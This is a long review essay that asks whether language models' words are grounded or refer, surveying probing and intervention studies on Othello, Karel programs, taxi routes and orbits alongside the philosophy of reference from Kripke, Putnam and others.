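Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, gave their matching procedure no labelled pairs. For each of ten classes of pictures, such as cats and aeroplanes, they averaged a vision model's vectors for the pictures and, separately, a language model's vectors for several phrases naming the class. They then used a computer to check every possible way to pair the two sets of averages and choose the one with the smallest total difference in similarities, as in the example with four items.

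Random pairing would get 10% of the classes right, and most of the vision models did better. DINOv2 did best, with up to 80% on the CIFAR-10 image collection and 100% on CINIC-10. Nearly optimal pairings were much less accurate. In a case where the best pairing was entirely correct, two standard methods that got stuck before finding it averaged only 34% and 38%.

In these tests, people had already sorted the pictures into classes. In another experiment by Schnaus and colleagues, software instead grouped the CIFAR-10 pictures into ten clusters by similarity, then matched the clusters to the ten class names. The best combination of models labelled 51% of the pictures correctly.

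The results for larger numbers of classes are less informative. Schnaus and colleagues used the correct pairing to select sets of classes on which the two models agreed especially well, then tested whether the procedure could recover that pairing. It often could for sets of fewer than 40 classes. This shows that such sets exist, but not that the procedure would work on an ordinary list of words. Schnaus and colleagues acknowledge that existing models do not allow matching of arbitrary embeddings, and that some concepts, such as freedom of speech, may appear in only one medium.

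In a further check, shuffling a correct pairing steadily reduced the measured match. According to a footnote, the results also hold for randomly initialised networks. An untrained network can preserve some of the similarities in its input, so part of a match may come from the input rather than from learning.

The clustering experiment resembles Bender and Koller's test with English text and unconnected photographs. Schnaus and colleagues show that similarities alone can link some words to the right pictures, which counts against the premise that text carries too little information about anything outside it. But they chose ten names they knew fit the pictures. Bender and Koller's learner would have to work out which of its many thousands of words apply to the photographs, and how many kinds of thing the photographs show. It would then have to say how many of the dogs are jumping, which requires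 more than naming a class.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes how Bender and Koller's octopus might use the same method. If he had a camera, he could compute vectors for his pictures and try different transformations until the pictures lined up with the islanders' words. He could then produce a picture of a coconut without having seen one. The proposal assumes the octopus already knows what the vectors for his pictures refer to. It also needs a much more detailed match than anyone has found between text and images, because with a coarse match he might produce a picture of a melon instead.

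### Translation as a test

Bender and Koller conceded that their conclusion would be in doubt if systems that learn from separate texts in two languages came to translate as accurately as those trained on translated pairs. Some systems have done this for single words. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Lample and colleagues adjusted the word vectors of one language until a network trained to tell the two languages apart could no longer do so. After some refinement, the resulting word translations matched or surpassed those of supervised methods for pairs such as English and Italian. Artetxe and colleagues instead paired words across languages by their patterns of similarity to other words, and their method worked even for English and Finnish.

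Translating whole texts is harder because it also involves word order, idiom and ambiguity, so these results do not fully meet the condition. Today's language models translate fluently, but they are a poor test because their web training text includes many translated documents. Even successful translation would show only that languages share a structure, not whether perception shares it too.

The same limit applies to a more recent result that may appear to show more. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to translate between the embedding spaces of different models, using a million passages for one model and a million different passages for the other. One part of the training penalised translated vectors that another network could distinguish from real ones, and another required a vector translated to the other space and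 back to end up where it started. For the best pairs of models, the translated vector was nearest to the correct one out of 8,192 in nearly every trial. For the worst pair, it was nearest to the correct one in 82% of trials.

Both spaces in these tests came from models that embed text. Jha and colleagues also tried CLIP, which had trained on images, but in the main experiments they gave it only text. Accuracy with CLIP ranged from near zero to 72%, depending on the other model and the direction of translation. On medical records, which are unlike the passages used in training, accuracy for two of the text-only pairs fell to 1%. The results are strong evidence that different text models arrange ordinary text in similar ways, but they provide little evidence about whether text shares a structure with perception.

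### Does a shared cause supply the meaning?

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, by Akhil Ramidi and Kevin Scharp, claims that embeddings of text, images, sound and brain activity have a common structure. The claim does not require models to be converging or their common structure to be accurate. Ramidi and Scharp reject the Platonic hypothesis, which they understand as the idea that this structure reveals the fundamental nature of reality. In both English and Portuguese, to take one of their examples, the word for "dragon" is close to the words for "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters. Since dragons don't exist, the example shows that a common structure can come from shared stories.

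Ramidi and Scharp think the structure comes from human experience. They adopt Søgaard's explanation of why related words occur together and extend it to photographs and other media. They propose that this solves the symbol grounding problem, because a model's words need only "the right co-occurrence patterns that are caused in the right way".

The causal story is plausible, but it weakens the claim that text matches perception. People tend to choose the same things to photograph and write about, such as birthdays, so part of the match between captions and photographs could reflect what people find worth recording. A camera that took a picture every minute, wherever it was pointing, would provide a better test. Ramidi and Scharp also acknowledge that embedding methods may impose some uniformity on data that would otherwise differ.

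Whether the proposal solves Harnad's problem depends almost entirely on what "in the right way" means. Newman's objection already showed why a match is not enough, so the causes have to connect "dog" with dogs. But dogs are only one cause of what people write about dogs. Other causes include films, insurance forms and other people's mistakes. The pattern around "dragon" has similar causes, even though there are no dragons. Ramidi and Scharp accept that not every word in such a system needs to be about something in the world. They then need a rule that determines which words are about something and when a model's state is wrong about its object, but they say they offer only a sketch.

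If they could supply such a rule, the word "dog" would refer to dogs because of how it came to be used, even if no vision model had ever existed. The match with images is useful evidence that patterns in the world reach a model through text, but it would not give the model's words their meaning.

Xie and Alanwar accept much of the same evidence but draw the opposite conclusion. They compare a language to a codebook in which each word is an index to content that a person's senses supply. In their view, a text-only model can learn how the entries are related, but can only infer their content from neighbouring entries. Both sides expect text models to recover the relations among concepts, so a closer match between text and images would not show which view is right.

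## Do models trained on sequences track the situations the sequences describe?

A recipe or the record of a chess game describes a situation that changes from one line to the next. A reader can work out things that no line states, such as what is in the bowl after step four. Bender and colleagues claimed that text from a language model is not grounded in "any model of the world". A network that tracked the bowl's contents while processing the recipe would be a counterexample, at least for a very small part of the world. Researchers have looked for such tracking mostly in small networks trained on games, programs or routes, because they know the true situation at every step in those cases.

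### Probes and causal interventions

A probe is a small model trained to read a given piece of information from a network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network keeps track of a lamp in short stories where characters switch it on and off. The researcher runs the network on thousands of stories, saves its activations at the end of each one, and notes whether the lamp is on at that point. The researcher then trains a probe on most of these examples to predict the lamp's state from the activations, and tests it on the rest. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Other probes are small neural networks, which can pick out more complicated patterns.

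Even an untrained network preserves some of its input, so researchers usually train the same kind of probe on one and compare the scores. But a large difference doesn't show that the trained network uses the information. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe two ways a probe can mislead. The network may store only a copy of the words so far, and the probe may have learned to compute the lamp's state from them. Or the network may contain information about the lamp that has no effect on its output.

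A causal intervention can rule out both possibilities. The researcher changes the activations so that the probe's output switches from "on" to "off", lets the network continue, and checks whether its predictions change to match a lamp that is off. Millière and Buckner give an example from grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a language model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". When Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

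### A network trained on lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A record such as "F5 D6 C3" lists where the players put their discs, but not what colour each disc is now.

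In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on such records. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move, and its training included neither the rules nor any indication that the tokens stood for squares on a grid. One version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on championship games. On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues also trained a version on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

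They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer of the network trained on random games, compared with roughly 26% on an untrained network.

Li and colleagues edited this information to test whether the network used it. Suppose it is Black's turn, and a line on the board contains a black disc, then a white disc, then an empty square. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, there would be nothing to trap, and the move would be illegal unless it trapped a disc in another line. To make this kind of change, they adjusted the network's activations in small steps until the probe's output changed to the new colour. An edit at a single layer did not last because later layers could still use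 unedited information from earlier moves, so Li and colleagues repeated the edit at five layers.

For an edited board with eight legal moves, for example, they compared those moves with the network's top eight predictions, then counted the illegal moves among the predictions and the legal moves missing from them. On average there were 0.12 such errors per board, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. For 1,000 edits that produced boards no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. This second result is especially informative because no list of legal moves leads to such a board, so the network can't have learned which moves are legal there by associating them with a familiar list.

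*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why linear probes failed even though the edits worked so well. The probes had been trained to classify discs as black or white, but the network encodes them as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The same pattern of activations therefore represents a black disc on one turn and a white disc on the next. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified about 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with about 75% for a linear probe for black, white and empty.

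This made the edits much simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of a single vector to the activations at each layer:

x′ = x + αd

Here x is the original activation vector, d is the direction that the probe associates with "mine", and α sets the size of the change. The edited network made 0.10 errors per board. When the researchers instead removed a disc by adding the "empty" direction, the network made 0.02 errors per board, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

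However, the board does not fully explain the network's predictions. From about mid-game on, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that when few squares are empty, simpler rules may be enough to find the legal moves. Even late in the game, editing the board changed the predictions as expected, so the network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

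The finding extends beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned similar features of the board, with up to 99% accuracy in a test that used no labelled boards.

### Programs in a grid world

Bender and Koller argued that a model trained only on Java code could not learn what the code does. Jin and Rinard (2023) tested a related claim in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, using Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Their programs used five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker and put one down.

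The training data were 500,000 strings of text. Each contained five starting grids, the five grids that resulted from running a program on them, and then the program. The strings never showed the grids between commands. After training, the network received new sets of starting and final grids and had to write a program that turned each starting grid into its final grid. It succeeded 92.4% of the time.

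While the network wrote each program, Jin and Rinard used probes to look in its activations for the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it was facing an obstacle. A probe might have learned to run the commands itself, so they gave the commands false meanings and worked out where the robot would have gone. They then trained new probes to predict these false positions from the same activations. If the activations contained only a list of commands, a probe should be able to learn the false meanings as easily as the true ones.

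| Type of probe | True meanings | Left and right swapped | All five commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The probes always scored best with the true meanings, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the network itself represents some of what the programs do. Swapping left and right should lower the score only slightly, since the robot's path is then mostly a mirror image of the true one. But the most powerful probe still scored 76% when every command had a false meaning, so its 82% for the true meanings is weak evidence on its own. The probes' accuracy rose along with the network's success at writing programs in the second half of training, which suggests a connection. However, Jin and Rinard changed only what the probes had to predict, not the network's activations,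 so they did not test whether the network uses the robot's position when choosing the next command.

The experiment does not directly refute the Java argument, because the training strings include input-output examples, which Bender and Koller count as partial grounding. They added the condition that developers would have to equip a model to identify and interpret such examples, and Michael replied that no special equipment is necessary. This result supports Michael's reply, because Jin and Rinard used a standard transformer and trained it only to predict the next token. The experiment does not show what a model could learn from programs with no examples of their results.

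### Stories, places and dates

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) studied two language models that had already been trained on ordinary text, rather than on Othello records or Karel programs. Both were then trained further on two sets of passages. One set, called Alchemy, lists the contents of several beakers and then describes a series of actions on them. To know what a beaker contains at the end, a reader has to combine the starting list with each action. The other set consists of games generated by TextWorld, a program for creating text adventures, in which objects change place or condition. Probes could recover the state of individual objects from both models. The original training on ordinary text seemed to matter more for this than the further training on the passages.

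This is closer to the octopus's situation than Othello is, but the evidence is less complete. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) discusses these results and points out that a probe can extract information that the model doesn't use.

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for a map of the world and a timeline in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave the names of places and other entities to the base versions of Llama 2, which range from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and saved the activations at the last token of each name. They then fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, by choosing the weights W that minimised

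‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

A contains the activations and Y the true coordinates or dates. The second term penalises large weights, so the probe is less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. The predicted positions form a recognisable world map when plotted.

The map suggests that the model organises what it has read, because a model could store thousands of separate facts without arranging them so that one set of weights recovers the latitude of any city. But the map provides little evidence that the model has inferred anything the text doesn't state. Encyclopedias give the coordinates of cities and the dates of people's lives, and other pages say that one town is 50 kilometres north of another. A model could therefore learn where Paris is by reading it, whereas no Othello record gives the colour of a disc. The probes alone also don't show that the model uses the map. Testing that requires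 an intervention, like the one Chen and colleagues made on city coordinates.

### Good directions from an incoherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, question whether legal predictions and accurate probes are enough to show that a network has learned how a domain works. They describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, yet on more than 99% of turns no column is full, so any move it picks is legal.

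Two stricter tests have been proposed. The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two different sequences that lead to the same situation, as it should. The distinction test uses sequences that lead to different situations. If a continuation is possible in only one of those situations, the model should allow it only after the sequence that leads there.

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi directions in Manhattan. Each training sequence contained a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "East, North". Some models trained on the shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest after random changes to the length of each street (to imitate traffic), and others on random routes. The models trained on the shortest routes produced the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

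| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location read by a probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A perfect map would score 1 on compression and distinction. The models trained on shortest routes scored far lower, although a probe could usually recover the taxi's location from their activations. When two routes led to the same corner, the models usually treated the driver's options from there as different, though they should have been the same.

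Vafa and colleagues drew a map from the routes generated by the model trained on random routes. The map included streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others on bridges. Occasional errors do not explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to true routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

They also forced the models to take detours. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced with a different legal turn, the model trained on shortest routes completed only about two thirds of its journeys without an illegal turn. With a 10% chance, it completed fewer than one in ten. The model trained on random routes still completed 97% when half of the turns were random detours. The variety of routes in the training data clearly matters, since shortest routes contain little information about what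 to do after a wrong turn.

Othello-GPT did better on the same tests when it was trained on random games. That version did well on both and kept making legal moves after random or unlikely ones. The version trained on championship games did poorly on both, so Li and colleagues' main finding holds under these stricter tests only for training on random games.

Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fully determined the answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further clues after each set. Its score for compression, which measures this kind of consistency, was only 0.21. GPT-4 is an old model, so this result is more a warning about how to interpret success on a test than a measure of what current models can do.

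### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law. They trained one on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly.

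Their test was to see how the network generalised from a small amount of new information. They gave it further training in which it had to predict the gravitational force on a planet, with the true force supplied at only 1% of the points. A network that had learned Newton's law should have been able to fill in the rest. Its predictions for planets in our own solar system were poor. Vafa and colleagues then repeated the exercise with thousands of solar systems and searched for the formula that best described the predicted forces. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and to the inverse square of the distance between them:

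F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

For one sample of solar systems, the best formula was instead F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. Four other samples each produced a different wrong formula. When Vafa and colleagues used a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

They also gave three leading models of mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of planets and a few of the forces, and asked for the remaining forces. Most of the results were poor. But they labeled the forces only as "outcomes" in the prompt and tested just five solar systems, so the results are weak evidence about whether the models had learned the physics.

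Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. When they trained a network to print the board, the printed board was often wrong, but its legal moves frequently matched those on the true board. They suggest that the network recovers "enough of" the board to calculate legal moves. But a transformer first trained on Othello games learned to identify which player had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one without that training. Legal moves alone do not reveal who has more discs, so the network had apparently learned something else about the board.

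Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in their reply *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure on orbits partly to how Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so neighbouring positions began training with unrelated embeddings. Even after training, the embeddings reflected the layout of space only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as numbers and added random noise during training so that it learned to tolerate its own small errors.

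What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it received. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less accurately. With only two, the reverse was true. The physics suggests why. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + aΔt²

A planet's last two positions show its speed and direction. A network given only those two positions has to calculate something equivalent to the planet's acceleration due to gravity to predict the next one well, while a network given 100 positions can fit a curve to them and extend it.

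Liu and colleagues treat representing the ellipse as a lesser achievement than representing the force, because the ellipse does not explain the motion. They may be right about science, but the distinction matters less for the grounding problem, because a network that represents the shape of an orbit is tracking something about the planet whether or not it also represents the force. Their evidence also comes only from probes. They did not edit the network's representation of the force to see whether the predicted position changed, or repeat Vafa and colleagues' test on new tasks. Their networks were small and trained only on simulated orbits, so the results do not directly apply to the language models of 2026.

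### About the board, or about the moves?

Othello-GPT is still the clearest case of tracking, so it is the best one for asking what a model's internal state represents. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations according to several leading theories. One of these, associated with the philosopher Fred Dretske, holds that a state can represent something only if it carries information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. Othello-GPT's activations carry information about the board. But the board follows from the list of moves, so the activations also carry information about the list, and this condition alone does not determine which of the two they represent.

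The edits give a better reason to think the model's state represents the board rather than the list of moves. Many different lists lead to the same position, and the version trained on random games largely treats them alike, as it should if its state represents the position. The edits to unreachable boards are even harder to explain in terms of lists, because no list leads to those boards and so the edited state can't be representing one. If "patterns in move lists" means which moves tend to follow which, the state represents more than those patterns.

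But it is less clear which board the state would be about. A computer generated the random games, so nobody played them on a physical board. Their "board" is a set of 64 positions and the relations among them, and anything with the same structure would do equally well. The games don't fully determine even the layout. Rotating an Othello board by half a turn, or reflecting it across either diagonal, turns every legal game into another legal game. The random games therefore fit four layouts of the squares, much as "is next to" fitted eight arrangements of the compass, and the researchers chose one when they labelled the squares for their probes.

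This may not matter for an abstract game. A square in Othello may be nothing more than its relations to the other squares, just as the number three is arguably nothing more than its place among the numbers. If so, a network that had learned all the relations between squares would have nothing further to represent about them. Beakers, cities and planets are different because they exist apart from the text that describes them, and the text can be wrong about them.

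The championship games fall in between, since people played them. Suppose a player put a disc on C3 but the move was officially recorded as D3. Othello-GPT would process "D3", and a probe would find a disc on that square. The network's state is mistaken if it is about the players' board, but correct if it is about the recorded game. Editing the activations would give the same result either way, because it shows only how the network uses the state to predict the next recorded move. Calling the state mistaken requires a reason to think its function is to track the players' board and not just the record, for example that training selected it for doing so.

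## Can a model's words refer because people's words do?

A language model's sentences might be about Paris even if none of its internal states are. The people who wrote its training text used "Paris" to refer to the city, and the model's word may refer to the city because theirs did. This proposal relies on externalism about reference, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts the speaker may not know.

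### How people refer to things they know little about

An older theory, associated with Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, holds that speakers associate a description with each name, and that the name refers to whoever fits the description. Saul Kripke argued against this theory in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). In one of his examples, a person has heard of Richard Feynman in the marketplace, knows only that he is a famous physicist, and could hardly tell him from another physicist, Murray Gell-Mann. When this person says "Feynman", the name still refers to Feynman.

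In Kripke's account, a name refers through a chain of uses. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, and the name spreads from speaker to speaker. Someone at the far end refers to him because the chain leads back to him, even if they have forgotten where they heard the name. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, divides this account into two parts. First, someone fixes the reference by naming a thing that is present or by stipulating that the name applies to whatever fits a description. Other speakers then pick the name up, and Kripke thinks each must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition.

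Hilary Putnam made a similar case about words for natural kinds. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech and believe much the same things about both. But if one of them points to an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so their word "beech" must apply to beeches and not to elms. A few experts can identify the trees and everyone else defers to them, an arrangement Putnam called the division of linguistic labour.

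He also imagined Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers seems exactly like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. Before chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but they referred to different liquids because each community had learned to use the word around its own. If this is right, the history of a word's use can help explain why "cat" applies to cats and not to the cherries in Putnam's other argument, even though the same sentences would be true either way.

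### Ants, Luke and the language model

In 1981, Putnam described an ant whose path through the sand happens to form a recognisable caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and doesn't intend to draw him, so Putnam concluded that the line does not in itself depict him. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt the example to words. At a picnic, ants leave tracks that happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", just as Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem.

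Suppose that Luke first hears of Peano in a one-sentence article that mistakenly says something about him that is true of Gödel instead. This is Luke's only substantial belief about Peano. On the description theory, Luke's "Peano" would therefore refer to Gödel, and if he repeated the article's claim in a message, the message would be true, which seems wrong. Mandelkern and Linzen say that Luke's word refers to Peano because he has joined a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A language model trained on the article might produce the same sentence. Neither Luke nor the model has had any contact with Peano, and nothing Luke knows about Peano explains why his word refers to him.

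Mandelkern and Linzen use this to answer the argument that form cannot supply reference. A model's input consists of strings whose history of use connects them to things, whether or not the model has access to that history. They note that Bender and Koller make a different claim, that a model cannot *learn* how words relate to things. The two positions are compatible, since the octopus's messages could be about coconuts even if he had no idea what a coconut was.

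Mandelkern and Linzen argue that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community. They leave open whether models do. One might require members to make some of the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". But this requirement may not exclude text-trained models, since relations among words are what they are best placed to learn.

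They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. If he learned to exchange messages competently, most people would accept that he could refer to Peano. The case is good evidence that isolation from the world need not prevent reference, but it is weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy is a person and readers will assume he means something by his messages.

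### Does the model need an intention?

Kripke's condition on passing a name along is the greatest difficulty for this argument. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the idea that a speaker must intend a name to pick out whoever fits their beliefs, since Luke would fail that test. They find it more plausible that a speaker must intend the word to refer to whatever its history in the community determines. This intention can't require explicit thoughts about linguistic communities, because young children refer to things without them. An implicit intention may be enough, but it is unclear whether a model can have one, since intending might require, for example, consciousness or goals of one's own.

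In the model's favour, Mandelkern and Linzen mention research suggesting that models learn to represent writers' communicative intentions to predict their words. But representing someone else's intention is different from having it, since a historian can work out what a general intended without sharing that intention.

Koch assumes that models have no mental states at all, which is the harder case. He asks whether Kripke's condition requires a matching intention or only the absence of a conflicting one, such as the plan to name an aardvark. A system with no intentions would automatically meet the weaker requirement. That cannot be enough for reference, because a random letter generator has no conflicting intentions either, and Koch agrees that if one happened to print "Kripke was a philosopher", it would not have produced an English sentence. He therefore also relies on training to preserve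 reference. A model prints "Obama" because people wrote "Obama" to refer to him, whereas the generator's output has no such connection.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies to Mandelkern and Linzen that intentions hold Kripke's chain together. He also argues that history without intentions would not fix reference even for people. History can explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, since no XYZ was around when people on Earth used the word, but it cannot explain why the word does not refer to oxygen, which was present on all the same occasions. Deferring to chemists does not solve this. What chemists count as water varies with the task, from filling a warm bath to running an experiment sensitive to isotopes, and something has to determine which of their uses other people defer to.

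The oxygen example is a good objection to a purely causal theory, but a weaker one against the idea that models inherit reference. Earlier speakers presumably supplied whatever made "water" a word for the liquid and not for oxygen. A child who learns the word today doesn't have to supply it again, and a model might not have to either. The point about intentions is more serious because it concerns what every new speaker must contribute. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models had the required intentions, or if reference did not require speakers to defer to their community, but he doubts that either is true.

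*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* takes the firmer position that meaning requires intentions that models cannot plausibly have, and that deference cannot replace them. It also tries to explain how people can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from the outputs. These claims are consistent, since people can learn a tree's age from its rings even though the rings are not statements about age.

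### Changing the theory to fit machines

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever respond to such difficulties by revising externalism. In *Making AI Intelligible*, they argue that theories of meaning have been "excessively anthropocentric". Philosophers developed these theories for people, so the theories may mention features of human speakers that are not essential to meaning. The intention Kripke describes could be one of these features. If it serves to keep a name connected to the same person as speakers pass the name on, the question is whether anything in a model's training does the same.

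This approach doesn't rule out machines merely because they differ from people. But it needs a way to tell which human features are essential, or almost anything could count as meaningful. For example, a photocopier also keeps a name connected to the same person, which raises the question of whether that is enough for its copies to refer.

### Libraries and photocopiers

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald think that a model's words refer because people's words do. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), they examine the idea, associated with the psychologist Alison Gopnik, that a language model is a "cultural technology" like a library or a printing press. Such technologies pass on what people have written but have no beliefs, desires or intentions. Lederman and Mahowald call this view bibliotechnism.

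They distinguish basic from derivative meaning. They stipulate that only a being with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic meaning, as a biographer does when writing "Shakespeare". The same word in a printed copy of the biography has derivative meaning, because its meaning depends on what the biographer wrote. Even if the wind blew a loose page into a broken photocopier that copied it by accident, "Shakespeare" on the copy would refer to the poet. If so, a device can pass on reference without intending anything, which gives defenders of inheritance a way around Kripke's condition.

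However, models mostly produce new sentences, so Lederman and Mahowald have to explain how these can have derivative meaning. They start with simpler programs, one of which copies words at random from a collection of text. Each copied word keeps its reference, but if the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they think the whole string means nothing, since the words are together only by chance.

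A better program takes a sentence and replaces any name with another. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the original sentence's structure. Preserving grammar is not always enough, since random substitutions can produce grammatical nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald therefore require that the program's output depend on whether its source text is intelligible. As a rough test, they suggest that the program should produce intelligible text from an intelligible source and gibberish from gibberish. Today's language models would almost certainly pass this test.

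One might object that a model doesn't copy words, since it stores weights rather than pages and may build a name from several tokens. Lederman and Mahowald can reply that the low-level mechanism doesn't matter, just as it doesn't matter that a photocopier responds to ink rather than words. A greater weakness is that they don't analyse "intelligible", although in their account intelligibility largely determines which sentences have meaning.

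### A name the model made up

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the view they have just defended. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them. The model described "Marion Starlight", an eighteenth-century figure who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, became increasingly paranoid, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Maximilien Robespierre. But presumably nobody in the training data had used it for him, so the model could not have inherited the reference from earlier use.

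In a second task, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it and uses those names to describe the picture. Nobody could have referred to these parts before, because they did not exist. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to manage this task but had not tested it systematically.

They consider several places from which the name might get its reference:

| Source of the reference | What follows for "Marion Starlight" | Difficulty |
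|---|---|---|
| Earlier uses of the name | It does not refer to Robespierre | It seems to refer to him |
| Human feedback in training | It can refer if the model has had RLHF | A model without RLHF could probably do the task too |
| The developers' intentions | It refers if they built the model to produce meaningful text | The same model built for another purpose would print the same words without meaning |
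| The user's intentions | It refers to whoever the model's description fits best, because the user intends it to | A random process could generate the same prompt, with no user |
| Readers' understanding | It refers to whoever readers would take it to mean | Readers could understand the same words if wind formed them in sand |
| The model's own intentions | It refers to Robespierre because the model intends it to | Whether models have intentions is disputed |

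The view about developers has some appeal because machines can report things that nobody has thought of. A precise thermometer may display a temperature that no one has considered, and the number stands for that temperature because of the designers' general intention. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, which appeals to design intention in its subtitle, rejects Koch's claim that models join human chains of communication but still holds that their outputs can be true or false.

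Lederman and Mahowald think the appeal to readers, which they find in Cappelen and Dever's book, is the most promising option for bibliotechnism. It must still distinguish a model's sentence from the same sentence formed by wind in sand, without referring to the attitudes of whatever produced the sentence. Lederman and Mahowald's own account of causal sensitivity might help, since the wind does not respond to whether anyone's writing is intelligible.

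Kripke's theory allows another possibility that is not in the table. Speakers can introduce a name with a description, and Koch suggests that a model could in principle do this too. The words in the description would inherit their reference, and together they would determine who "Marion Starlight" was. But the details that Lederman and Mahowald report do not clearly single out Robespierre, since Louis Antoine de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and were executed with him. So the description alone may not be precise enough to fix the name's reference.

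Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the simplest explanation may be that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. They connect this with interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Saying that someone wants coffee explains a trip to the café much more simply than describing their cells would, whereas saying that an apple wants to reach the ground predicts its behaviour less well than gravity does. They say that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should take made-up names as some evidence that models have intentions, though they do not claim to have proved the view.

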